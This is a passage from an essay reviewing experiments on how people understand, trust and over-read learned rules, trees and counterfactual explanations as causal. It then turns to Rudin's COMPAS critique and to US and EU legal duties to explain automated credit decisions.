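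The second experiment tested this explanation on the city and mushroom rules by adding quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that couldn't all be true. To pass, people had to notice this and choose the other rule. Among those who passed, the preference for longer city rules disappeared (from 0.20 to −0.03), and the preference for longer mushroom rules weakened from 0.37 to 0.28.

So misreading "and" may explain part of the preference. But the share of people who failed the quiz also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The harder quiz probably removed many careless readers as well as those who misunderstood "and", and the experiment can't separate the two groups.

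### Percentages and sample sizes

In the third experiment, people saw figures for each film rule. One pair looked like this:

- If a film is in English, it is rated as bad: 518 of 995 films (52%).
- If a film is in English and came out in 2010, it is rated as bad: 29 of 55 films (53%).

The percentage is called the rule's confidence, and the number of cases it is based on is the rule's support. The second rule has slightly higher confidence but much less support. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40% to 65%, while the first rule's runs from about 49% to 55%.

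People tended to prefer rules with higher confidence only when they saw the figures (a correlation of 0.24). Support made no detectable difference, whether or not they saw the figures. This fits a bias called insensitivity to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small one, where the share varies more from day to day.

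Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, discuss twenty biases that might affect people who read learned rules. Nearly all the evidence comes from other tasks. Researchers have tested only a few of the biases on learned rules, including the misreading of "and" and the neglect of sample size. Another bias, "confusion of the inverse", is clearly relevant to rules. In the insulin table, 30% of insulin users have kidney disease, but 48% of people with kidney disease use insulin, and a reader can easily mix up the two figures. In one experiment, about half the participants mostly gave estimates that matched the inverse probability.

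Kliegr and colleagues also suggest remedies that software could apply, such as giving counts as well as percentages, adding confidence intervals, and avoiding ambiguity about "and" with wording like "bank tellers who are feminists". Software could also remove redundant rules, because people tend to believe statements they have seen repeatedly.

Showing counts has reduced errors in other probability problems, but participants in the film experiment saw counts next to the percentages and still gave no detectable weight to the number of films. Counts alone or confidence intervals might work better, but the experiment did not test them.

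Some of the twenty biases also have opposite effects. People often want extra information even when it can't affect their decision, which might make them like longer rules. But weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, which might make them dislike a rule with a weak condition added. So we can't predict from the list which rule a reader will prefer, and Kliegr and colleagues call for experiments to find out.

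### Relevant and familiar conditions

For the fourth experiment, crowdworkers rated how strongly each condition pointed to an outcome, such as whether an Academy Award would suggest that a film had a good rating. For city rules, people's preferences had a correlation of 0.31 with the highest relevance score among a rule's conditions and 0.29 with the average score. For mushroom rules, where people rated whole features such as cap shape, the correlations were 0.27 for the highest score and −0.11 for the average.

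One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a whole rule convincing. Longer rules are more likely to include one, which could be another reason why people sometimes prefer them.

The traffic rules showed no such effect. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest this may be because the rules' features, mostly geographic regions, are strongly correlated with accidents but don't cause them. If so, people look for causes when they judge a rule, but the experiment didn't ask them about causes.

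The fifth experiment tested the effect of recognition. People who have to guess which of two cities is larger tend to pick the one they have heard of, so they might also prefer rules with familiar terms. The researchers estimated familiarity using PageRank, a measure of how prominent a Wikipedia article is in the network of links between articles. They found no statistically significant relationship between PageRank and plausibility. But PageRank is only a rough guide to what a crowdworker recognises, so this result is weak evidence about whether familiarity matters.

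### Whether people can use the rules

Other researchers have tested comprehension by giving people a model and problems to solve with it. An early study, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011), compared four formats: decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid; binary trees; ordinary if-then rules; and "oblique" rules, whose conditions can combine several features (for example, "spending minus income is above zero"). People using tables answered more accurately, quickly and confidently, and found tables the easiest to use. Larger models generally led to more errors and slower answers.

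This is consistent with the preference for longer rules, because a rule can take more effort to apply and still sound more convincing. People's ratings of how understandable a model is can also depend on the subject. In another 2011 study, by Allahyari and Lavesson, 100 students rated larger models as more understandable for a dataset about employment, a subject they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller ones for a dataset about contact lenses.

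Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared decision trees with weights, which are the amounts each feature adds to or subtracts from a score. They trained one neural network to classify wines and another to classify mushrooms, then built a surrogate tree and a set of weights for each network. They watched 24 students think aloud while using these explanations, then ran an online experiment with 340 people, after excluding another 300 who failed a comprehension check.

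Each person saw trees, weights or a mixture of the two. In 40 trials they predicted the network's answer, and in another 40 they tried to reverse its answer by changing one feature. They sometimes had the explanation on screen and otherwise had to rely on memory.

People who could see a tree predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. When people had to rely on memory, both figures fell to 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. People shown weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in front of them. Neither format was better overall. The weights group did better on wines from memory (72.3% to 63.9%), but the tree group did better on mushrooms with the explanations on screen (78.7% to 65.6%). Trees with three levels were not significantly harder to use than trees with two.

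Reversing the network's answer was more difficult. For wines, people in the tree group succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the weights group. In the think-aloud study, people with a tree often moved a feature across one of the tree's thresholds, which is a sensible way to change the tree's answer. But the researchers' simulation of participants suggests that this rarely worked for wines, because the thresholds did not match the points at which the network changed its answer, even though the tree and the network agreed on 90% of the cases people saw. Some people may therefore have failed this test despite understanding the tree perfectly.

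### Plausible, easy to use and wrong about causes

A rule can be plausible and easy to apply and still be wrong about causes. In an earlier study by Paulheim, described by Fürnkranz and colleagues, people gave high ratings to the rule that a city has a high quality of living if it has hosted the Summer Olympics, and low ratings to a rule based on how many records were made in a city and how many companies it has. Both rules are easy to apply and good at identifying cities with a high quality of living. But the Olympics have mostly gone to wealthy cities, so the rule doesn't show that hosting them would make a poor city a better place to live.

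Paulheim also found that people trust a rule more when its conditions seem to belong together. For example, "European capital of culture" seems to belong with "many book publishers" but not with "many airlines founded". Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a program that favours conditions with related meanings and loses little accuracy by doing so.

One example comes from data on unemployment in France. Some rules used latitude and longitude, some used population and area, and others mixed the two, but all of them divided the country in much the same way, into mainland and overseas departments. A program that chose latitude and longitude because they go together would probably produce a more convincing rule, but that rule would pick out nearly the same departments, and the causes of unemployment there would be the same.

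## Experiments on what people believe and do after seeing an explanation

The people who found the Olympics rule plausible only rated it. Nobody asked them whether a poor city should bid for the Games, so we can't tell whether they thought the rule described a cause or just a good way to spot pleasant cities. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, used salaries instead of cities and asked people what someone should do.

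### Advice for Tom

Tešić and Hahn studied counterfactual explanations, which describe a change in the inputs that would have changed a model's output, for example "if you had asked for a smaller loan, the system would have approved it." They suspected that such statements could mislead, because people also use them to talk about causes. Suppose a runner loses a race after taking a painkiller that made her tired. People are more likely to blame the painkiller if she could have taken another one without that side effect, because she would then have run better.

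In the first experiment, 93 people in Britain and Ireland imagined that a friend called Tom wanted to earn more, and considered nine factors: having an advanced degree, working in the public or private sector, hours of sleep, owning a smart watch, owning an office plant, expensive haircuts, expensive clothes, frequent skiing and renting a penthouse. The control group heard nothing about AI. The prediction group read that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The explanation group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

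Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect employees who have the factor to earn more and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary. The two ratings can differ a great deal. People who rent penthouses probably earn more, but renting one won't get Tom a raise. The recommendation question is close to Woodward's test for an explanation because it is about what would happen if someone changed the factor.

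The explanation group was more willing than either of the other groups to recommend acting on the factors, even the office plant, although ratings for the plant were generally low. The exceptions were the degree and the sector, which people already thought would affect Tom's pay.

Compared with the control group, people who knew that an AI system used the factors expected those factors to predict salary better. Seeing the explanations made no further detectable difference to this expectation. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed people's beliefs about causes but not about what predicts salary.

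The second half of that conclusion rests on failing to find a difference between groups of about 30 people. It is also slightly odd, because learning that a plant alone would have changed the prediction should be good evidence that plants predict salary.

Tešić and Hahn report a small effect on recommendations, 0.03 on a scale where 1 would mean that a person's group accounted for all the variation in the ratings. That figure is consistent with an analysis that treated all 837 recommendations, nine from each person, as if they came from different people, which makes a result look more certain than it is. A rating can also rise a little for reasons other than a belief about causes. A plant is cheap, so someone who thinks there is a tiny chance it matters might reasonably tell Tom to buy one.

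They considered the experiment too small and ran another with 271 people, about half of whom also read a warning about correlation. Among people who didn't read the warning, explanations again raised recommendations and had no detectable effect on expectations. This time a prediction without explanations also raised recommendations, but less than a prediction with them.

Nobody in these experiments saw a tree, but the insulin tree yields a statement of the same form. If this patient had not used insulin, the tree would have put her risk at 6.2%. A reader who concludes that she should stop taking insulin makes the same mistake as someone who recommends the plant. Real trees usually have several conditions, though, while each explanation for Tom had only one. Tešić and Hahn suggest that explanations with more factors might change causal beliefs less, because people find simple explanations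 more convincing. They expect explanations to change causal beliefs more in subjects that people know less about than salaries.

### Accurate rules and wrong doses

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, each with 45 people, on choosing an insulin dose, where a mistake can be dangerous. The participants were not diabetic, but they imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and used a program that advised them on their dose.

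The researchers invented the program and gave it fixed rules, such as advising a lower dose before a certain amount of exercise and a higher dose after less than six hours' sleep. Some people saw only the advice. Others also saw a rule, for example that the program advised a lower dose because it was below 10 degrees outside and would have advised a normal one above 30. The rest saw examples of similar past situations and the right dose for each.

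The first experiment tested whether people understood the program. After 18 practice rounds, they predicted its advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules named the right factor more often than the others, but even people with no explanation named it nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither rules nor examples made people detectably better at predicting the advice. People took the test from memory, which may have lowered the rules group's scores, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that people predict a model's answers much better with a tree in view.

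People who had seen rules also felt they understood the program better than people who had seen no explanation. Across all participants, however, how well people thought they understood the program had no detectable link to how well they did.

In the second experiment, the program was right only two times in three because the researchers had shifted some of its thresholds. For instance, the correct dose was higher above 26 degrees, but the program raised the dose only above 31. On a 28-degree day, a rule could therefore describe exactly how the program reached its advice even though the advice was wrong for the patient.

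People got feedback during practice, so they could learn when the program made mistakes. In the 30 test rounds, those who saw rules or examples followed its advice more often than those who saw neither, but did not make detectably better decisions.

The two results are consistent if the explanations made people follow both good and bad advice. Suppose there are only two possible doses, and the program is right in 20 of the 30 rounds.

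| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person without rules | 16 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Person with rules | 19 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 26 | 22 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the person with rules follows both good and bad advice more often, so she takes three more correct doses and three more incorrect ones. The experiment's main measure counted all the advice people followed, right or wrong.

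The evidence about rules is also fragile. Each group had about 15 people, and the reported result excludes one person in the rules group who followed the advice only a third of the time. Van der Waa's team say the exclusion affected the result, and even with it the difference between rules and no explanation was barely significant. The result for examples was much clearer.

Several participants said that the explanations were useful but lacked a causal rationale, and some wanted to know why a particular rule held. Clancey reacted similarly to the tetracycline rule. These comments suggest that not every reader mistakes a rule for a reason. Van der Waa and colleagues think the missing rationale is the main reason the explanations didn't help. That seems plausible, but they couldn't test it because no group in their experiments received a rationale.

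### Rules that hide what a model uses

The rules in the insulin experiments described the program correctly, but a surrogate's rules may misdescribe the model they are meant to explain. People who rely on a surrogate's rules can therefore trust a model they would reject if they saw the model itself.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested this with law students who knew at least a little about bail decisions. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime if released. It used race and gender, which the students had said a model should leave out, but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates, which they most wanted it to consider.

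Forty-one students took part in the main study. Each saw either the model itself, which was readable, or one of three rule sets that imitated it with 97% to 99% fidelity. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 9.1% |
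| Rules with both kinds of feature | yes | yes | 10% |
| Rules with neither | no | no | 70% |
| Rules with only the features students wanted | no | yes | 88% |

The students' written reasons suggest that they mainly looked for race and gender in the rules. When the rules left these out, most students trusted the model, though almost nobody trusted it after reading the model itself.

Each group had roughly ten students, so the exact percentages mean little. The 9.1% is probably one student, and the gap between 70% and 88% could be about two, so the study can't show that adding the features students wanted made any difference. Still, the gap between about 10% and at least 70% is large enough to take seriously.

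The students wrongly concluded that the model ignored race. The study didn't ask what they thought made defendants flee, but it does show that people who know a subject fairly well can judge a set of rules by whether the right features appear in it. A doctor who approves a risk model because its rules mention diabetes and blood pressure might be doing the same.

### "Because" and "if"

Given a rule such as "if insulin, then 30%", a doctor could tell a patient that her risk is high because she uses insulin, or that it would have been lower if she had not used it. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared these two wordings in four experiments with 731 people.

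In some conditions, people learned about an app that judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit to drive. The explanation for one drinker was that he was under the limit "because he drank on a full stomach", or that he would have been over it if he had drunk on an empty one. In other conditions, the app judged whether chemicals were safe to handle, using technical measures that participants were unlikely to know. People first saw cases with explanations, then new cases without the app's answers.

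When the app was right, people found the "if" wording more helpful than the "because" wording, but it did not help them predict the app's decisions any better. When people decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical, their decisions matched the app's more often with the "if" wording.

That advantage was not consistent. People did better with "if" when the app's answer was that someone was under the limit or a chemical was safe, but better with "because" when the answer was that someone was over the limit or a chemical was unsafe. In each case the better wording mentioned the danger, so the result may depend more on whether the explanation mentioned the danger than on whether it used "if" or "because".

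The experiments with wrong answers are more relevant to learned rules. The researchers reversed the app's decisions and explanations so that, for example, drinking less would put someone over the limit. People judging drinkers found these explanations much less helpful and often ignored what they had seen. Their predictions matched the reversed app's decisions 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 66% for the original app. For chemicals, the figures were 52% with the reversed app and 56% with the original.

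People could reject the drinking explanations because they already knew what alcohol does. The chemicals were fictional, so people had no such knowledge about them, and neither version of that app was really right or wrong. Readers of the asthma rule, like the people judging drinkers, knew enough to question it. Someone reading a rule about an unfamiliar blood marker is more like the people judging chemicals, and could accept a rule that had the direction of the effect backwards.

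Celar and Byrne measured how helpful people found the explanations and how well their judgements matched the app's, but not their beliefs about causes. In the drinking cases a causal belief would have been correct anyway, since drinking on an empty stomach does raise blood alcohol. The experiments with blicks give some reason to think that "because" would mislead people more than "if", but Tešić and Hahn found that "if" can mislead them too. None of these studies tests whether the two wordings lead to different causal beliefs when the feature is only a symptom.

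### What people take to the next task

An explanation may also affect decisions unrelated to the case it explained. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran one study in which laypeople played an investment game and another in which property professionals estimated the asking prices of real German flats. Participants worked alone, with an AI system's predictions, or with its predictions and explanations of how features affected those predictions.

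The explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information and how they thought the task worked, and these changes affected how they behaved in related tasks. People also showed confirmation bias, favouring whatever agreed with what they already believed, so misconceptions could persist and even build up.

This is evidence that explanations can change what people believe about the world, even when they have experience in the field. But the new beliefs needn't be causal. Suppose a model that predicts the prices of flats takes into account whether a grand piano appears in the photographs. An estate agent who learns this from an explanation can sensibly use it to estimate the price of the next flat. She would be mistaken only if she told the owner to hire a piano. Estimating a price doesn't require her to distinguish these two uses of the explanation, but advising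 Tom does.

Confirmation bias could make learned rules especially misleading when they are partly right. A reader who already suspects that insulin strains the kidneys would see the 30% leaf as evidence for this, although the same leaf would appear if insulin protected the kidneys.

### Whether a warning helps

In their second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tried the obvious remedy of warning people that a correlation is not a cause. People who saw explanations were told that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor associated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations were also about these correlations. The warning appeared on its own page, and people saw a reminder before they answered the questions.

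At least for the few minutes of the experiment, people who read the warning with the explanations were less willing to recommend the factors than people who read only the explanations. Their ratings no longer differed detectably from those of people who saw a prediction without explanations. The warning did not detectably change how well people expected the factors to predict salary. This is the desired result, because a correlation is a good basis for prediction.

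However, the warning nearly gave away the answer to the question about recommendations, so some people may have lowered their ratings because they could tell what the researchers wanted. A doctor who sees the same warning under every risk score would probably stop reading it. The warning also removed only the increase that the explanations had added. A prediction without an explanation had already made people more willing to recommend the factors, so they may still have read the factors as causes to some extent.

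Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned their law students that the explanations were correlational and not causal, and most of those who saw rules without race and gender still trusted the model. The studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different things. Every law student got the warning, so we don't know how many would have trusted the model without it. The students also made a different mistake. To avoid it, they would have had to realise that a model can use race even when an accurate imitation of it does not, which is much harder to infer from the word "correlational" than the conclusion that Tom shouldn't buy a plant.

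A more specific warning might work better. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain what they want to know. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, who looked at explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit.

The nine people usually read correctly what an explanation displayed. When it didn't contain the answer to a question, they rarely said so and instead inferred an answer from an assumption. One explanation was a counterfactual listing the smallest changes that would get an applicant a better score. Seven people assumed that the listed features had mattered most to the original score. Another explanation used curves to show how one applicant's score would change as a single feature changed, and all nine assumed that the same trends held for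 other applicants. A reader of a decision tree could easily make a similar mistake by assuming that one branch applies to everyone.

Seeing several explanations side by side didn't reliably correct these misreadings, even though the right answers were on the screen. Some people took any apparent agreement between two explanations as proof that they had read the first one correctly.

The researchers then built a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer a user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says so, gives the reason, and offers another explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people. Some saw only an explanation, some used a version of the chatbot that stated the explanation's limits without offering another, and some used the full version. Participants could not use the chatbot during the test. Six of the ten test questions could not be answered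 from the explanation, so the right response to those six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| | Explanation listing each feature's contribution | Explanation using curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also offers another explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The figures are the shares of unanswerable questions that people recognised as unanswerable. People who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on the questions that had answers, with their accuracy on the list of contributions rising from 67.6% to 80.4%, so they had learned to tell the two kinds of question apart rather than just to choose "cannot tell" more often. Some of the gain over the explanation alone may come from practice, since people with a chatbot spent several more minutes on the study. The comparison between the two versions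 of the chatbot is fairer because they took about the same time.

Xuan and colleagues did not test trees or rule lists, and all their questions were about the model. This matters for the remedy because the chatbot can answer a question about the model, such as which feature counted most towards a score, by running another analysis of it. Lakkaraju and Bastani had some success with a similar approach. They let six more law students ask for rules that showed how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one student trusted the model.

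Neither approach can work in the same way for a patient who asks whether insulin is damaging her kidneys. Further analysis of the insulin tree can't answer her question, because the tree would be the same whether or not insulin did any damage. The software could tell her this, but users of the chatbot that only stated its limits still missed at least half of the unanswerable questions. To offer her something better, the hospital would need a trial or medical knowledge from outside the model.

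### The experiment still needed

None of the experiments described here showed people a learned tree or rule list and then measured what they believed about causes. Bastani and colleagues' quiz question about helping smokers quit came close, but it tested whether students could read the tree, so students who used the tree as a guide to intervention gave the expected answer.

A better experiment could reuse the counts from the insulin table, with insulin renamed "drug K" and kidney disease renamed "condition M". Every participant would get these counts, but in a different format chosen at random:

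- a plain table;
- a tree that splits on the drug, with the counts in its leaves;
- a rule list, "if drug K, then 30%; else 6.2%", with the same counts;
- a tree that splits on the condition and predicts who takes the drug.

Participants would then estimate how many of 100 new patients from the same population who take the drug have condition M, and how many would have it if they had never taken the drug. The first answer is about 30. The counts don't determine the second, so participants should be able to say that they can't tell. They should also all have to give a best guess, because otherwise the analysis would include only those confident enough to name a number.

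The guess gives a simple measure of how causally someone has read the counts:

causal reading = (30 − guess) / (30 − 6.2)

Someone who guesses 30 thinks the drug makes no difference, and scores 0. Someone who guesses 6 thinks the drug accounts for almost the whole gap between the groups, and scores about 1. A guess of 18 scores about 0.5.

If people scored higher with the tree or the rule list than with the table, the format itself would be making them more likely to see a cause. If they scored equally high with all three, the problem would be a general tendency to read associations as causes, and replacing trees with tables would not help. The reversed tree tests whether the format also affects which way people think the cause runs. People who see it might be more inclined to think that the condition leads patients to take the drug, even though the counts are the same in every version.

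Half of each group could also read that doctors had decided who got the drug by tossing a coin. A high score would be correct for them, since the counts would come from a randomised trial. An experiment without this comparison couldn't distinguish people who understand when a causal reading is justified from people who give the same answer regardless. A warning could be tested the same way. A good one would lower the scores only of people who hadn't read about the coin.

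The experiment would need a little over 100 people per format to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in Tešić and Hahn's first experiment, assuming it compared three formats and each person gave one answer. The comparisons involving the coin would need more people. Repeating the experiment with "insulin" and "kidney disease" in place of the invented names would show how much readers' own theories add.

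## When a rule is given as the reason for a decision

A patient who asks about insulin wants to know what is happening in her kidneys. A rejected loan applicant may have the simpler question of why the bank said no. If the bank uses a learned rule to decide on loans, quoting the rule seems to answer that question completely.

The strongest defence of treating rules as reasons is that some rules do make the decisions they are used to explain, and this defence is largely right. A 17-year-old can't vote in most countries because the voting age is 18. Nobody has to show that being 17 causes bad voting, because the rule alone settles who gets a ballot. A learned rule can settle a decision in the same way once a lender or a court adopts it, just as the short tree for chest pain settled which patients the Michigan doctors sent to coronary care. The defence fails when the rule didn't make the decision,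 either because an official glanced at it and then decided on other grounds, or because it comes from a surrogate model.

Unlike a voting age, a lender's rule is meant to screen out people who won't repay. Citing it to a refused borrower tells her how the lender decided, but also implies that something about her makes her a bad risk. The only support for that implication is how often past borrowers covered by the rule failed to repay.

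### A rule list that predicts arrests

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts and hospitals should use models that people can read instead of attaching explanations to models they can't. By "explanation" she means an account of the model, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works". She argues that if a surrogate model matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so any surrogate worth having must be wrong somewhere.

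Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors, and the company keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list that CORELS learned from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested within two years:

```
If male and aged 18 to 20: predict arrest
Else if aged 21 to 23 with 2 or 3 prior offences: predict arrest
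Else if more than 3 prior offences: predict arrest
Else: predict no arrest
```

She reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS on these data, with similar rates of both kinds of error. COMPAS is a modest standard. In a 2018 study of defendants from the same county, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that it was right about 65% of the time, while a model that used only age and number of past convictions was right about 67%.

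The short list has practical advantages too. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a 130-entry form has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a form with only age, sex and prior offences. Neither the list nor COMPAS considers the seriousness of the current charge. Anyone can see this by reading the list, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know it about COMPAS.

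Rudin would like a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. Others may have, since Bastani and colleagues' forest predicted diabetes somewhat better than a rule list did. In such a case, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable model.

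Rudin also thinks that a well-known accusation against COMPAS relied on a bad surrogate. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may combine age and criminal history in a way that ProPublica's model couldn't represent. Her reply doesn't address ProPublica's other main finding, that among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. The CORELS list could produce a similar disparity in errors without using race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in all of Rudin's datasets.

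The list fully explains its own predictions. It predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record based only on his age and sex. On his 21st birthday the prediction changes to "no arrest", although he presumably doesn't become more law-abiding that day.

The list doesn't explain why people reoffend. It predicts arrest rather than reoffending, and arrest also depends on where the police look. Prior offences might predict arrest because a criminal record makes it hard to find legal work, or because police watch people they have arrested before. The same three rules fit both cases, but help with finding a job would reduce arrests in the first and do little in the second. A judge can truthfully cite the rules as the reason for a prediction, but they don't help her choose a programme that would keep the defendant out of prison.

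### What American lenders must tell people

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required lenders in the United States to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) restates this duty for lenders that use algorithms. According to the circular, a lender must give its specific, principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

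The official commentary on Regulation B leaves little doubt that this duty extends only to giving the reason for the decision. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can simply say "length of residence". The CFPB, in a passage quoted by CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data, reminded lenders that they must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

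Picking out the "principal" reason can be harder than it sounds. Many lenders add up points for different factors, and the commentary lets them look for the factor on which the applicant fell furthest below average. The average can be that of all applicants or that of applicants who only just passed. With invented numbers, the choice matters:

| Factor | This applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
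|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 30 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 22 | 32 |

The applicant falls furthest short on income (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants, but on time in her job (by 22) when compared with those who just passed. Either reason would be lawful, but the first might prompt her to look for a better-paid job and the second to stay where she is. A lender with a rule list can name the rule that applied, but if the rule has several conditions, the lender still has to choose which to mention.

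The CFPB also describes the notices as an educational tool that helps people correct mistakes and "take steps to improve their credit status". Knowing the reason for the decision is enough to correct a mistake. But improving their credit status could mean getting a better score or becoming more likely to repay, and a notice need not distinguish between the two.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which had told lenders that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse them from giving specific reasons. It has also labelled its page for the 2023 circular as archived. As of late 2026, lenders must still give specific reasons, because the duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted.

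### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. The Court of Justice of the EU clarified what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent information that made her credit standing look very good. It also said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

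The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the agency to disclose its formula and the value it gave her for each factor. According to the Court of Justice, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because people need a concise explanation they can understand. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see. A list of three rules would probably meet this standard, while a tree with thousands of leaves probably would not, even though both describe a calculation exactly.

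The ruling, too, is about the reason for the decision, not the cause of the risk. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result. That would be a counterfactual explanation, the kind that made people more willing to recommend an office plant to Tom. The agency could give a true one without knowing whether the change would make anyone more likely to pay a phone bill.

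The court also said the explanation should enable people to contest the decision, which may require more than the rule. If the woman learns that her address counted against her, she can object that the agency has the wrong address. But to argue that her address is poor evidence of whether she will pay, she would need to know how addresses and unpaid bills are connected, and the ruling doesn't clearly entitle her to that information.

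The EU's AI Act adds a right for people affected by decisions made with the help of AI. *Article 86*, officially reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the "main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that involve a listed high-risk system and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, notes that the list includes credit scoring.

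This wording suits a case where a loan officer consults a rule and then weighs other factors, because quoting the rule alone wouldn't show how much it affected the decision. But the article doesn't require the lender to find out why people default. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect.

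Article 86 of the AI Act already formally applies, but a refused borrower would probably struggle to use it before 2 December 2027. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and lawmakers did not postpone Article 86. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Even after that date, the Act will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly.

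### One refused loan

A hypothetical example shows what can happen when an applicant acts on a true reason. A lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, which include how many credit cards each person had but not how regular their earnings were. Of the 300 with irregular earnings, 25% defaulted, compared with 5% of the 700 with steady earnings. People with irregular earnings often open extra cards to get through lean months, so 240 of the 300 had three or more, compared with 60 of the 700. The cards themselves have no effect on default.

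Of the 300 borrowers with three or more cards, 63 (21%) defaulted, compared with 47 (6.7%) of the other 700. The lender refuses anyone with an estimated risk above 15%, so its rule is "if three or more cards, refuse; else approve".

Ruth has irregular earnings and three credit cards. A lender rejects her application and gives "number of credit cards" as the reason, which is specific and true. She closes a card she hardly uses and applies again.

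| Ruth's situation | Lender's estimate | Decision | Actual risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular earnings, three cards | 21% | Refuse | 25% |
| Irregular earnings, two cards | 6.7% | Approve | 25% |
| Steady earnings, three cards | 21% | Refuse | 5% |

Closing the card changes the decision but not her risk of default. If she had found a job with a steady salary and kept her cards, her risk would have fallen to 5%, but the lender would still have refused her. The notice was an accurate guide to getting the loan, but not to becoming likely to repay it. This difference matters to her as well as to the lender, because she would have to deal with the consequences of a default.

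Suppose the next 1,000 applicants are just like the past borrowers, except that everyone with three or more cards has heard about the rule and closed enough to pass. The lender approves all 1,000 and expects 6.7% to default, but 11% do.

In reply to this sort of worry, Rudin says she thinks people can game a system mostly because someone designed it badly, and that improving one's credit score should go along with real improvement in creditworthiness. That is a good standard, but it is causal, and CORELS scores a list only on its errors and length.

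### When following the advice helps

Some advice of this form is good. Rudin mentions a notice telling an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. If she pays off $1,000 from her wages, her monthly repayments fall and she may well be a safer borrower. But if she pays it off by borrowing from her brother, her debt in the lender's records falls by the same amount even though she owes as much as before.

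Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan discuss this gap between a number and an action in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both kinds of notice single out a few features, and the researchers argue that this helps only if certain unstated assumptions hold. One is that changing a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Ruth can close a card, but "higher income" could mean overtime or a new job, and a new job would reset her time with her current employer, which the lender may also count.

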